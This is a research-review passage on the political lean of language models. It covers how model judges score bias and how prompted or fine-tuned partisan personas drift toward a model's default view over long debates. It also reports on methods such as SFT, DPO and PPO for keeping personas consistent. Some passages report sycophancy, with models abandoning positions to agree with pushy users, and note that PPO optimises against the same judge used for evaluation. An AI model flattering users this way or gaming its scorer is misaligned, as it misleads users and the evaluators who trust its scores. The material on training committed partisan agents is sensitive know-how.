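Open answers avoid the problems of forced choices, but the scorer is usually another model with its own political lean. *PoliticsBench* (2026) used three judges with different leans and first had them score three sample responses. On a scale where positive numbers mean left-wing, the left-wing sample averaged 50.1, the right-wing one −62.3, and the balanced one 15.5 instead of 0. The judges also agreed closely in the main test, so agreement between judges does not guarantee a correct zero point. However, there was only one balanced sample, and it may itself have leaned left.

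Such an error matters a lot for a claim that a model is neutral, but less for a comparison of the model before and after fine-tuning. If the error is the same in both scores, subtracting one from the other removes it.

Model judges' political leans may not distort their rankings much. *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news* (2026) compared models' partisanship ratings of 250 news segments with human ratings. Three commercial models with different reported leans did about equally well, with R² values of 0.82 to 0.84, where 1 is a perfect match. Two open models scored about 0.75. But some of the study's measures are correlations, which stay just as high if a judge places every segment slightly too far left.

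Spelling and punctuation may be a bigger worry for fine-tuned personas. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) altered both without changing what the text said, and found that bias scores from model judges are fragile when text is noisy. A model trained on raw forum posts writes more messily than its starting model, so some of the difference a judge finds between them could come from spelling and punctuation.

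Wachter and colleagues criticise PoliTune, among others, for relying on unvalidated model judges, although they also used a model to sort their responses. *Poli-Bias* (2026), a study of bias about international conflicts, used better checks. Its main judge came from a different developer than any of the models tested, and a second judge rescored everything. The study also hid the countries' names in some of the responses and had two people rate 50 pairs blind. Hiding the names made little difference. Researchers testing a partisan persona could hide party names in the same way.

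### The case for single questions

Single-turn tests take little computing time or money, so researchers can repeat them often enough to detect changes over time. Wachter and colleagues collected about 66,000 responses with roughly 40 hours of computing on graphics processors and less than $10 in fees. MIT CSAIL's *Peering inside political AI* describes researchers putting more than 12,000 prompts to 12 models almost every day for four months before the 2024 American election, which produced over 16 million responses. Long conversations are harder to repeat because they diverge, and by the tenth turn two models may be answering quite different questions.

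The answers can also be fairly stable. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested 43 models and measured agreement between repeated answers on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance. Median agreement was above 0.95 when they repeated the same prompt, though they had set the models to vary as little as possible. When the researchers reworded the instruction, agreement was about 0.7 among 33 models that answered most questions. *MillStone* (2025) cites research in which models, especially those with at least 34 billion parameters, were consistent across paraphrases and types of question, sometimes more than people are. Some of the instability in the factor analysis may therefore come from its use of small models, which are also the ones researchers most often fine-tune.

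Perhaps the greatest advantage is that people have answered the same questions. Aldahoul and colleagues could therefore place models on the same scale as 60,000 American voters, and every model fell on the Democratic side. When they used votes in Congress instead, the models looked more moderate, so the result depends on who the models are compared with. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025) gives a model one person's answers to all but one question in a questionnaire, has it predict the missing answer, and averages the predictions over many people. This makes the results more stable, but the method still scores only one answer at a time.

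A model's measured position may still be a poor predictor of its effect on people who talk to it. Aldahoul and colleagues also had voters discuss policy with models. When the researchers had told the model to argue for one side, voters moved towards its measured position by 3.5 percentage points on average. Models without such instructions had no detectable effect.

OpenAI and Anthropic also use single-turn tests to evaluate political slant, according to *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*. The same study shows that tests with longer conversations can now be large and comparable. It covered 7,500 conversations between six deployed systems and scripted users who were identical except for their politics and who pressed twice for a direct answer.

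## How assigned political identities change during long exchanges

Most tests of political personas in longer exchanges use personas set by a prompt. They are still relevant to fine-tuned models because they show which position a persona drifts towards during a conversation. In one test, researchers also used fine-tuning to change that position.

### Debates between prompted partisans

In *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates*, Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues (2024) staged debates between simulated Republicans and Democrats on gun violence, racism, climate change and illegal immigration. They used GPT-3.5, Mistral 7B and Solar 10.7B, all weak by current standards, and report mainly on GPT-3.5. The model wrote life stories for 40 Republicans and 40 Democrats, including their views on the four topics. A third speaker, told only "You are an American", showed the model's default view.

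The speakers took turns, and the model wrote each reply using the speaker's life story, the topic and everything said so far. Before the debate and after every round, the researchers asked each speaker to rate how serious the problem was from 0 to 10. They kept these ratings out of the transcript to avoid influencing later replies. They ran each debate 40 times with different life stories and averaged the results.

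The neutral speaker's ratings stayed about the same, and the partisans' ratings moved towards them. On every topic except illegal immigration, the neutral speaker leaned towards the Democrats' view, and the Republicans gave up much of their original position. Most of the change came in the first round, and little came after the third.

In a published example about climate change, a Republican named Andrew first doubts that humans are the only cause and warns that the proposed solutions would cripple the economy. By his third reply, his position has softened and he is open to a solution that "balances both sides". He still sounds somewhat like a Republican and keeps his party's priorities, considering illegal immigration more pressing than climate change.

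The partisans still moved towards the model's default view when the researchers removed the neutral speaker. Two Republicans talking only to each other also became more moderate. People who argue often compromise, but compromise can't easily explain this result, because it should leave two Republicans somewhere between their starting positions. Pairs of Democrats moved towards the default view too, though the neutral speaker took part in their debates.

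Discussion can make like-minded people more polarised. Taubenfeld and colleagues cite an experiment by Hobolt and colleagues (2023) that found this among Labour and Conservative supporters in England who discussed government policy. *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), which used a wider range of models and settings, found that models can also form echo chambers and reinforce each other's attitudes. It agrees with Taubenfeld and colleagues that in mixed debates, Republican personas moved towards the neutral speaker and Democratic personas largely held their positions. The evidence is therefore stronger that Republican personas drift than that like-minded personas always moderate each other.

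### Moving the default by fine-tuning

If partisan personas drift toward the model's default view, changing that view should change where they end up. Taubenfeld and colleagues tested this with Mistral 7B. They asked a partisan persona 100 questions about American politics and collected 20 answers to each. They then fine-tuned Mistral on these 2,000 answers with a low-rank adapter, which took under ten minutes on one graphics card, and reran the debates on the fine-tuned model with the personas' original life stories.

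After Republican fine-tuning, all three speakers rated climate change, racism and gun violence as less serious than before, and illegal immigration as more serious. The Democratic speakers' prompts still described them as Democrats, but their default views were more Republican. Democratic fine-tuning moved the ratings the other way or barely changed them.

The researchers also varied the rank of the adapter. The table shows how serious the neutral speaker rated racism to be at the end of a debate, and the model's score on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam that Korver and colleagues also used.

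| Version of Mistral 7B | Seriousness of racism (0–10) | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 8.4 | 59.0% |
| Republican, rank 16 | 5.1 | 57.6% |
| Republican, rank 64 | 4.3 | 56.3% |
| Republican, rank 128 | 2.5 | 54.3% |
| Republican, rank 256 | 1.9 | 48.6% |
| Republican, with an added DPO stage | 0.4 | 57.0% |

With imitation training alone, larger shifts in opinion came with larger losses in accuracy. The DPO stage, which trained the model to prefer Republican answers to Democratic ones, produced the largest shift with little loss of accuracy. But a rating of 0.4 may reflect a caricature, since the training answers were Mistral's own portrayal of a Republican and the study did not compare the result with real voters.

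This experiment is good evidence that fine-tuning changes the position that models drift towards in conversation. The drift that weakens a prompted Republican could therefore help a fine-tuned one stay Republican. Taubenfeld and colleagues go further and say that fine-tuning can make agents hold a view consistently, whereas a prompt's effect is temporary. Their debates don't fully test that claim, because all three speakers used the same fine-tuned weights. The Democrat arguing against the Republican had therefore also become more Republican, which would not be true of a real opponent talking to a partisan chatbot.

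### A hundred rounds without an opponent

A persona can also fade when nobody argues with it. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) prompted seven models, ranging from Gemma 3 4B to Gemini 2.5 Flash, to play eight fictional characters in conversations of more than 100 rounds. The characters included the vampire Lestat and Michael Scott from *The Office*, and none was partisan.

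In half the conversations, the user interviewed the character about its life and opinions. In the other half, the user asked for ordinary help, such as a shortbread recipe or a travel plan for Lyon. To compare a character's answers after different amounts of conversation, the researchers cut each conversation off at ten points, from before the first round to the end, and asked the same test questions at each point.

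The characters became less convincing over time, and their measured personality traits moved closer to those of the same model without a persona. When users asked for ordinary help, the decline was statistically significant by round 7, and the characters never recovered. In the interviews, the decline became significant only in the final rounds.

To measure the decline without a model judge, the researchers looked for word patterns that distinguished a character's answers from the ordinary assistant's. For the conceited hunter Gaston, these included the word "Magnificent". By the end of the conversations, the number of distinguishing patterns had fallen by 41 percent. The characters' patterns had become rarer and the assistant's more common, so the models were returning to their default behaviour rather than becoming incoherent.

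Larger models drifted less from their assigned personas, but even the largest drifted significantly. A partisan persona might drift differently from a vampire persona, since a model can lose a distinctive voice and still express the same political position. The interviews suggest that a partisan persona might last longer in a conversation about politics than in one about recipes. If so, a test that asks only political questions could overestimate how well the persona lasts in everyday use.

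### When argument strengthens a persona

Olejnik (2025), in *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, found that models kept more closely to their assigned ideologies, rather than drifting from them, when they replied to a challenge. He gave four small models political personas and compared their direct replies to 180 Reddit posts with their replies to a comment challenging each post. A model judge scored how well each reply expressed the persona's ideology, on a scale from 0.9 to 4.6. The models' average scores were between 3.39 and 3.75 for direct replies, and between 3.88 and 4.05 for replies to the challenge. Among far-left and far-right personas, the share of replies rated extreme rose from 42–64 percent to 69–85 percent.

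The ideology score rises with forceful language as well as with content that fits the persona, so some of the increase may come from stronger wording alone. A separate score for style, tone and stance barely changed. The challenging comment disagreed with the original post, not necessarily with the persona, so some personas may have been replying to someone on their own side. More importantly, each persona replied only once, so the result shows that a counter-argument can make a first reply more partisan, but not that the persona would still be as partisan after ten more replies.

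Longer debates between models often end in agreement. In *The Social Laboratory* (Reza, 2025), two copies of Llama 3.2 3B debated 362 topics, one as an evidence-driven analyst and the other as an ethicist concerned with values. The similarity of their final positions averaged 0.880 after three rounds and 0.892 after seven, where 1 means identical in meaning. These figures probably overstate the agreement, because two statements about the same topic can score as similar even when they take opposite sides. The personas were also not partisan, and Reza did not assign them opposing positions. When Reza instead told two copies of a larger model, gpt-oss-20B, to be contrarian, they struggled to converge unless the moderator sought consensus.

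The best evidence on when assigned views harden and when they converge comes from *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte, 2026). The researchers gave five models ten committed personas each, half strongly for subsidies for electric cars and half strongly against. One persona was a climate scientist who saw the subsidies as a moral necessity, and another was the head of a taxpayers' union. In each of 20 rounds, every persona read the others' latest statements, wrote its own and answered a six-question survey. Its answers placed it between −1 (against) and +1 (for). In a control condition, the personas answered the same survey for 20 rounds without discussion, though they could see their own earlier answers.

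The researchers measured how far personas moved on average from their starting positions, in either direction, and how many stayed on their original side. The spread in the last two columns is the standard deviation of the ten final positions.

| Model | Average move, alone | Average move, discussion | Still on own side after discussion | Final spread, alone | Final spread, discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
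| GPT-4.1 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 100% | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.11 | 0.17 | 100% | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.08 | 0.24 | 97% | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.16 | 0.33 | 90% | 0.58 | 0.39 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.26 | 0.51 | 60% | 0.41 | 0.18 |

Every persona in every model stayed on its original side when there was no discussion. After discussion, the outcome depended heavily on the model. Claude Opus 5's personas moved furthest. By the end, 20 percent had crossed to the other side, and another 20 percent had presumably finished exactly in the middle.

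The GPT-4.1 personas that supported subsidies became more supportive during the discussion, moving from an average of +0.67 to +0.91. GPT-4.1's personas ended up even further apart when they answered the survey alone, so repeatedly answering the questions in character may have been enough to cause this shift, without any arguments from opponents. The discussion may have slightly limited it.

In a separate test with less committed personas, the researchers gave the agents group labels, told them what each group thought and made them give more weight to their own side. Only GPT-4.1's agents moved further apart, with their spread rising from 0.47 to 0.58. Group identity may not have caused this, because their spread had also risen, to 0.60, when they answered alone without labels or discussion.

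The choice of model therefore seems to matter most, followed by how firmly the prompt commits the persona to its side. An instruction to be contrarian also slows convergence, and a moderator can speed it up. It's unclear why the newer GPT-5.6 Sol gave way more than GPT-4.1, especially as larger models held on to their fictional characters better. Perhaps some newer models portray a persona as someone a good argument can persuade. The study had only three to five runs per model and covered two economic issues, so its ranking of models may not hold for abortion or immigration.

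Some convergence is realistic, because people change their minds too. But in *DEBATE*, prompted agents agreed with one another more and sooner than people did.

### Three possible causes

One proposed cause is that assistant training makes models too agreeable. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) used a judge to classify the model's position at each turn of 300 five-turn conversations. The position stayed the same in only 31.5 percent of them. When the simulated user argued for one side, the model adopted a view it hadn't shared at the start 44 percent of the time. Most of these models started out neutral, however, and giving up neutrality may be easier than giving up an assigned political identity.

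*User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar increase over five turns. Simulated users with political personas kept arguing their case. Four models without assigned personas endorsed left-wing users' arguments 48 percent of the time on the first turn and 82 percent on the fifth. For radical-right users, the figure rose from 9 to 19 percent. Agreeableness can explain why both figures rose, but not why the models endorsed left-wing users' arguments so much more often. The gap remained when left-wing and right-wing users defended the same position, and when two opposing users took part in the same conversation.

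Agreeableness also poorly explains why two Republicans made each other more moderate, since an agreeable Republican should agree with a Republican ally. It doesn't easily explain why Lestat faded while helping someone plan a holiday, either. None of these experiments compared the same model before and after assistant training, so they measured agreeableness without testing whether that training causes it.

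The influence of the model's default behaviour explains those two cases better, and it is the only one of the three causes that researchers have tested by changing it. When Taubenfeld and colleagues changed the default, the simulated partisans shifted in the same direction. The 41 percent loss of distinguishing patterns in *Persistent Personas?* also fits this explanation, because the characters became more like the default assistant specifically.

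Other speakers can also influence a persona's opinions. Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues compared several mathematical descriptions of how opinions changed in debates between the less committed personas. For Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best description was a drift towards one fixed point, as one would expect if the model had a default view. For GPT-4.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, the best description was that each persona averages its opinion with the others' but stays partly attached to its initial opinion.

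I doubt that averaging explains the result for Claude Opus 5. Its less committed personas had a final spread of 0.16 after discussion and 0.14 after answering alone, so they converged just as much without other answers to average. The description that best fit Gemini also changed when the researchers switched the topic to a four-day working week. A good fit is therefore weak evidence about the cause.

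The remaining explanation is that the persona prompt becomes a smaller part of what the model reads:

share = tokens in the persona prompt / all tokens in the context

Luz de Araujo and colleagues suggest that a prompt may lose influence as a conversation grows because it makes up a smaller share of the context, but they did not test this explanation. For example, a 200-token prompt makes up half of a 400-token context but only 1 percent of a 20,000-token one.

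Their results suggest that the prompt's share of the context can't by itself explain the drift. The longest conversations contained between 60,000 and 110,000 tokens, depending on the model. A 200-token prompt would make up at most about 0.3 percent of such a context, yet the characters had lost well under half of their distinguishing patterns. Models evidently don't give every token equal weight. Characters also faded more when users wanted ordinary help than in interviews with the same number of tokens. The interviews may have reinforced the role through both the questions and the model's earlier answers in character.

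The debates between partisans support the same conclusion, since the largest changes came in the first round, when the transcript was still short. Researchers could test the effect of dilution directly by repeating the persona prompt at intervals while keeping the rest of the conversation the same. If dilution is an important cause, this should slow the drift. Fine-tuning should then help too, because a persona stored in the weights isn't diluted as the context grows.

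### Fine-tuned models over several turns

No published experiment appears to have trained a model as a committed partisan and then tracked its views through a long argument with a model that has different weights. Methods exist for training models to keep a persona, but they don't show how long the effects of ordinary partisan fine-tuning last.

In the closest experiment, Elbouanani and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B on political articles from either Wikipedia or Grokipedia, the encyclopedia made by Musk's company xAI. Both datasets covered the same 52,304 subjects, so the main difference was how each encyclopedia wrote about them. The models then had five-turn debates with simulated users from across the political spectrum.

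The table shows how much more often each model endorsed left-wing users' arguments than right-wing users' on the final turn. The figures are in percentage points and account for the position the user defended.

| | Starting model | Trained on Wikipedia | Trained on Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 16.2 | 13.1 | −1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 14.3 | 8.6 | 0.1 |

Training on Grokipedia removed left-wing users' advantage in both models. Elbouanani and colleagues describe the smaller model's preference as reversed, but the gap of −1.2 points is not statistically distinguishable from zero. A gap can also disappear because a model starts endorsing almost everyone or almost no one, and the gaps alone don't rule that out.

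The effect of the political text was still visible on the fifth turn, after four rounds of argument, so fine-tuning probably affects more than the opening answer. But the researchers reported only the final turn for the fine-tuned models, so it isn't clear whether the effect was growing or fading by then. They also measured whose arguments the models accepted, not whether the models defended a position of their own, and training on an encyclopedia, even a slanted one, doesn't teach a model to argue as a party member.

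*DEBATE* offers some evidence that fine-tuning can reduce excessive agreement. After supervised fine-tuning, simulated participants changed their positions more like real participants did. But the training data came from real discussions, so simulated partisans trained on standalone tweets or survey answers might not show the same improvement.

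## Training models to hold an identity over many turns

Models prompted to play a role in a debate drift towards their default view. Three studies have tried to prevent this kind of drift by training models to keep an identity through a long exchange. Their models played members of real councils and courts, invented people, and Flemish political parties. In all three studies, the models also kept receiving a description of who they were or what they stood for, which could have helped them keep the identity.

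### Learning from real meetings

In *Point of Order*, Merrill and Srivastava (2025) trained models on public Zoom recordings from the District of Columbia's Court of Appeals, a school board in Albemarle County, Virginia, and a district council in Waipā, New Zealand. Automatic transcripts usually label people "Speaker 1" and "Speaker 2", and the numbers don't carry over between meetings. But Zoom's gallery view highlights whoever is talking and shows that person's name, so a program could read the name off the screen and attach it to the words. This produced 122 transcripts totaling about 1.72 million words.

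GPT-5 then tagged each turn with what the speaker was doing, such as proposing a motion, asking for clarification or expressing a concern. Its tag matched the majority choice of human annotators 81.5 percent of the time. Each training example contains up to 1,024 tokens of discussion, followed by the next turn of the person the model is learning to imitate. The discussion includes the speakers' names and, in one version, the tags.

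The researchers fine-tuned adapters for Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and gpt-oss, which have 70 to 120 billion parameters, and compared the results with the same models before fine-tuning. Both versions received a system prompt with a summary of the person's views and manner, sample remarks, and statistics such as how often the person asks questions. The models then held simulated meetings, speaking in a fixed order. A simulated clock advanced one minute for every turn and another for every 100 words, so an hour of meeting contained fewer than 60 turns.

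Two kinds of classifier, trained on the real transcripts, scored the results. One judged whether a turn could plausibly have come from the intended person. Without tags, fine-tuning raised the share of turns that passed from 26–38 percent to 51–58 percent. The other classifier picked the speaker from the whole group, and its accuracy rose from 15–20 percent to 23–31 percent.

To measure drift, Merrill and Srivastava compared the two ends of each simulated meeting:

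drift = accuracy in the last tenth − accuracy in the first tenth

Fine-tuning reduced the drift in speaker recognition in 12 of the 18 pairs compared (three models, three institutions, with and without tags). Across all 18 pairs, the average size of the drift, ignoring its direction, fell from 0.128 to 0.080.

Four of those pairs account for the entire improvement. In the simulated court hearings, gpt-oss and Qwen lost between 0.30 and 0.45 when they had only a prompt, whereas the fine-tuned versions changed by at most 0.16. Without these four pairs, the average drift is about 0.06 before training and 0.07 after it. The court dataset was also the smallest, with only ten hearings. Fine-tuning apparently prevented a severe loss in one setting, but the evidence that it makes personas steadier in general is weak. On the plausibility test, the fine-tuned models' scores mostly changed more during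 a meeting than the prompted models' did, but the change was upwards.

### What kept the speakers recognisable

Oddly, a persona becomes more recognisable as a meeting goes on. Merrill and Srivastava suggest that the format of the training data explains this. The models learned to speak in response to earlier dialogue, and a simulation starts with hardly any. As the transcript grows, it looks more like the training examples. If this explanation is right, a model trained on standalone tweets would not have this advantage in a long conversation.

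The simulations also protected the personas in a way that an ordinary chatbot conversation would not. The models received only the last 1,024 tokens of the meeting, or roughly the last 10 to 20 turns, since the real speakers' turns averaged about 50 to 110 tokens. Once this window was full, the persona prompt stopped shrinking as a share of the input, and an opponent's arguments eventually dropped out of it. The persona's own earlier statements dropped out too, so the model could not use them to stay consistent with a position it had taken an hour before.

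When the researchers removed the system prompt, the share of turns that passed the plausibility test fell from 64 to 34 percent for models fine-tuned with tags, and from 32 to 9 percent for the same models without fine-tuning. The fine-tuned models without a prompt did about as well as the original models with one. Training had stored part of the identity in the weights, but the models still relied heavily on the prompt. Removing only the behavioural statistics from the prompt raised the fine-tuned models' score to 89 percent, so a longer prompt was not always better. These are overall scores, so they don't show whether the weights or the prompt limited the drift.

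Fine-tuning may make a simulated board member sound more like the real one without making it any more reliable about where that person stands. The closest measure of this reliability is how often a simulated speaker's vote agreed with what the speaker had said earlier, as judged by GPT-5. With tags, fine-tuning lowered this rate in all three models, from 89 to 70 percent in gpt-oss, 93 to 74 percent in Llama and 67 to 59 percent in Qwen. Without tags, the rate rose in two models and fell slightly in the third. The margins of error are wide, and GPT-5 agreed with the majority of human raters on only 71 percent of such cases.

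### Rewarding a model for staying in character

In reinforcement learning, unlike supervised fine-tuning, a program scores conversations the model has generated itself, and training makes high-scoring output more likely. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, used this method to train Llama 3.1 8B to play a chat partner with a life story, a student with a preferred way of learning, and a therapy patient. The patient role is a good test because models without this training tend to portray a depressed patient as recovered within a few turns.

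The researchers defined three measures of consistency. All use a model judge J, which gives 1 if two pieces of text are consistent and 0 if they are not. If P is the description of the persona and r₁ to r_T are the lines the persona speaks, then

prompt-to-line consistency = (1/T) × Σ J(P, r_t)

line-to-line consistency = (1/(T − 1)) × Σ min J(r_i, r_t), summed from the second line on

A line's score is the minimum over all earlier lines i, so it is 0 if the line conflicts with any of them. To measure question-and-answer consistency, the researchers ask the model several questions about its persona after each line and count how often its answers match the description.

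One example shows why the choice of measure matters. A persona named Ethan is described as coming from Wisconsin and working on sustainability for a brewery. In his first line, he says that he grew up in the Pacific Northwest and works in search and rescue, and he keeps to this story afterwards. The judge marked two of his five lines as contradicting the description, a prompt-to-line score of 0.6. His line-to-line score could still be perfect, because his lines don't contradict one another. In longer conversations with two of the untrained models, prompt-to-line scores fell while line-to-line scores rose, presumably because the lines that had strayed from the description agreed with one another. A model that was supposed to be conservative but argued as a progressive from its first line would also pass the line-to-line test.

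Abdulhai and colleagues used prompt-to-line consistency as the reward. They began with supervised fine-tuning on dialogues that three small models had generated while playing the personas, then used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method. At each turn, the model receives the description and the conversation so far, and writes a line. Llama 3.1 70B judges the line's consistency with the description, which determines the reward. PPO makes lines with higher-than-expected rewards more likely, while limiting how much each update can change the model.

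### Results by length of conversation

The table gives the average prompt-to-line scores in conversations of different lengths.

| Role and model | 10 lines | 20 lines | 40 lines | 60 lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat partner, starting model | 0.488 | 0.609 | 0.665 | 0.714 |
| Chat partner, supervised | 0.980 | 0.970 | 0.995 | 0.977 |
| Chat partner, PPO | 0.980 | 0.980 | 0.970 | 0.993 |
| Student, starting model | 0.848 | 0.798 | 0.823 | 0.829 |
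| Student, supervised | 0.760 | 0.825 | 0.903 | 0.817 |
| Student, PPO | 0.990 | 1.000 | 0.997 | 0.990 |
| Patient, starting model | 0.738 | 0.680 | 0.638 | 0.571 |
| Patient, supervised | 0.673 | 0.573 | 0.473 | 0.523 |
| Patient, PPO | 0.953 | 0.900 | 0.884 | 0.877 |

The starting model's score clearly fell as conversations got longer only when it played the patient. PPO helped a great deal in that role, but the PPO model's score also fell somewhat with length, even though the researchers state that consistency stays stable or improves after PPO. As a chat partner, the supervised model did as well as the PPO model at every length.

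Each score is an average over a whole conversation, so it understates how far a persona has slipped by the end. If the 60-line conversations began like the 40-line ones, the starting model's last 20 lines as the patient would have averaged about 0.44, compared with 0.86 for PPO. PPO's advantage late in a conversation is therefore probably larger than the table shows.

It is less clear how much of that advantage a human reader would notice. PPO trained the model to maximize its scores from the same judge that later evaluated it, and the judge makes mistakes. In one published conversation, it marked three of a student's five lines as contradictions although, according to its explanations, they fitted the description. Overall, it agreed with human raters on 75 to 90 percent of prompt-to-line judgements, depending on the role. Abdulhai and colleagues report that people who rated a small number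 of the PPO model's conversations confirmed the improvement.

The description also stayed in the prompt at every turn, so PPO taught the model to follow whatever description it was given rather than to be one particular person. The result is weak evidence of whether a model trained on one party's text would keep that party's views without a description in the prompt.

Larger models have the same difficulty. Without this training, Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.639 as the patient and Qwen3-32B scored 0.459. Much newer models can also fail to account for a persona while doing a task well. In *AgentPersonaBench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 set up a new device for a persona who distrusts social media. They completed the steps correctly but filled the home screen with photo-sharing and public-feed apps.

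### Why the studies disagree about supervised fine-tuning

Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that models trained with supervised methods tend to drift, while Merrill and Srivastava find that supervised fine-tuning reduces drift. Most of the disagreement comes from the data the models learned to imitate. Abdulhai and colleagues' simulated patient learned from dialogues by models not yet trained for the role, including ones in which the patient had fallen out of character. It learned those lapses too, and its overall score of 0.561 was below the starting model's 0.657. Merrill and Srivastava's simulated council members learned from real people, who keep the same identity throughout a meeting.

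The studies also made different comparisons. Merrill and Srivastava compared fine-tuned models with prompted ones. Abdulhai and colleagues criticise supervised fine-tuning mainly in comparison with PPO, which started from the supervised model and then trained directly on the score. Merrill and Srivastava measured whether a classifier could recognise the speaker, while Abdulhai and colleagues measured whether a judge thought each line fitted a description. A simulated council member who changed position but kept a characteristic tone of voice would do well on the first measure and badly on the second.

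The results by conversation length support the criticism only for the patient. Even there, the supervised model lost 0.15 between 10 and 60 lines, while the starting model lost 0.17, so supervised fine-tuning didn't cause the drift, though it didn't fix it either. A group's own conversations would probably be much better training data than those generated by a model that already drifts.

### Party agents in coalition talks

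Van Mulders and colleagues came closest to training committed partisans and having them argue with opponents. They simulated the talks between the nationalist N-VA, the Christian democratic CD&V and the liberal Open Vld after the 2019 Flemish election. For each party, they trained an adapter for Gemma 3 27B on the party's manifesto. An untuned Gemma turned each manifesto passage into questions from imagined citizens, each with a preferred answer that restated the party's promise conversationally.

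Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers taught the model to speak as the party ("we will") instead of describing it from outside. DPO then trained it to favor those answers over opposing and noncommittal ones, so that it would not revert to neutrality under pressure.

At every turn of the talks, a search program added up to five relevant passages from the party's manifesto to the agent's input, as limits the agent must not cross. After the parties stated their positions, a broker drafted an agreement and refined it over four rounds. The researchers ran the talks three times on each of 22 policy topics, from education to animal welfare.

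They describe the agents as maintaining "partisan consistency under extended negotiation". Four rounds is not very long, though it might be enough to reveal drift, since the prompted Republicans and Democrats in Taubenfeld and colleagues' debates made most of their concessions in the first round. But Van Mulders and colleagues did not score how partisan each agent was in each round. Their evidence comes from the final agreements. Another model, Qwen3.6 27B, traced every provision back to the parties' opening statements and manifestos:

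| Origin of the provision | Share |
|---|---|
| A manifesto promise, intact | 43.7% |
| A manifesto promise, weakened | 13.7% |
| A combination of different parties' promises | 13.7% |
| An opening statement, but no manifesto | 6.8% |
| No source found | 22.1% |

Many manifesto promises therefore appeared in the final agreement. This doesn't show that the agents kept defending them, because the broker wrote the agreement and could have included a demand that an agent had given up in the second round.

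Even if the agents held their positions, the retrieved passages could be the reason. An untrained Gemma might also keep to a manifesto if a program showed it the relevant promises at every turn. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites research by Li and colleagues that found significant drift within eight rounds. If such drift happens because the prompt loses influence, retrieval would counteract it by supplying fresh reminders. In *ContextEcho* (2026), which studied long programming sessions, a single reminder restored a model's original assistant persona without retraining. Tests with placebo reminders suggested that much of the effect came from a general reset rather than the reminder's content.

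Van Mulders and colleagues report no comparison that removes the supervised stage, DPO or retrieval, and list such comparisons as future work. A fairly small experiment could separate the two main explanations, training and retrieval, by running trained and untrained agents, each with and without retrieval, and scoring every statement they make. If the trained agents without retrieval gave way in the third round and the untrained agents with retrieval did not, retrieval would explain most of the agents' consistency.

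### The broker and the winner

The researchers also calculated each party's influence on the agreement. A party earned three points for each promise that survived intact, two for each that survived in weaker form and one for each combined provision it contributed to. N-VA came first in all three simulations, with an average of 40.0 percent of the points. CD&V averaged 31.8 percent and Open Vld 28.2 percent.

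The broker was N-VA's own fine-tuned model, prompted to act as a neutral go-between. The researchers counted N-VA's influence from the text this broker wrote, so N-VA's lead may partly reflect the broker's training. Their initial tests make this more likely, because an untuned broker favoured moderate parties even though it had the same figures on each party's voting power. The researchers treat this as a reason to use a party's model, but it also shows that the choice of broker can affect who wins.

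The arrangement is partly realistic, because the largest party usually leads such talks in Belgium. N-VA's share of influence was also smaller than its 50 percent share of the coalition's seats. A biased broker may therefore make the simulation more realistic but a worse test of whether the party agents can keep their positions. Having CD&V's model draft the agreement in some runs would show how much N-VA's win depended on the broker. The researchers also leave alternative brokers to future work.

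The study compared the simulated provisions with the agreement that the three parties actually signed. About 10 percent appeared in it fully and 36 percent partly. Provisions taken intact from a manifesto matched at least partly 53 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for those with no manifesto source. This difference helps in deciding which parts of a simulation to trust, but the matches are weak evidence of good negotiating. Real coalition agreements draw on manifestos, so a program that copied promises from the three manifestos at random would also match some of the text, and the study doesn't report how much.

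### Consistency with a description and fidelity to a group

A model can keep to its description perfectly and still misrepresent the people it is supposed to resemble. Consistency means that its statements agree with the description or with each other, while fidelity means that it behaves like real members of the group, some of whom change their minds. Suppose that 20 percent of a party's supporters would soften their view of a tax after hearing a good argument against it. A model that softens half the time overstates that share by 30 percentage points. If training stops it from ever softening, it becomes perfectly consistent but understates the share by 20 points. Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that their reward treats identity as static and may penalise justified changes.

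*DEBATE* includes a human benchmark for this. Groups of four people discussed a topic over three rounds, and the researchers measured how much the spread of their opinions (the standard deviation on a six-point scale) changed. They then had Llama 3.1 8B simulate such groups, before and after supervised fine-tuning on real messages from other human groups.

| Change in the spread of opinions | People | Starting model | Fine-tuned model |
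|---|---|---|---|
| Public posts | −0.08 | −0.18 | −0.11 |
| Private ratings | −0.10 | −0.34 | −0.06 |

Fine-tuning removed most of the starting model's excess agreement, and the simulated people's private opinions then converged slightly less than real people's did. In one example, a real participant distrusted mainstream news throughout the discussion. The starting model's version of this participant announced "a change of heart" and ended up at the opposite end of the scale, while the fine-tuned model's version remained distrustful. A reward for consistency would also have prevented that reversal, but it would have discouraged the changes of mind that real participants made.

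Harry and Feng (2026), in *Personas Are Not People*, cite personality research finding that a person's behaviour varies more between situations than people differ from each other. A committed party member, for example, may be combative at a rally and conciliatory at a family dinner. Harry and Feng prove, under two assumptions, that a fixed persona cannot reproduce the part of this variation specific to the person, however detailed the description. In their alternative, the situation determines which identity is active, such as parent or employee, and the model then acts out that identity. This came closer to real people's variation on all five personality traits they tested. But it failed to reproduce the main finding of a real survey on recruiting patients for clinical trials, and no system they tested captured much of what was specific to individuals.

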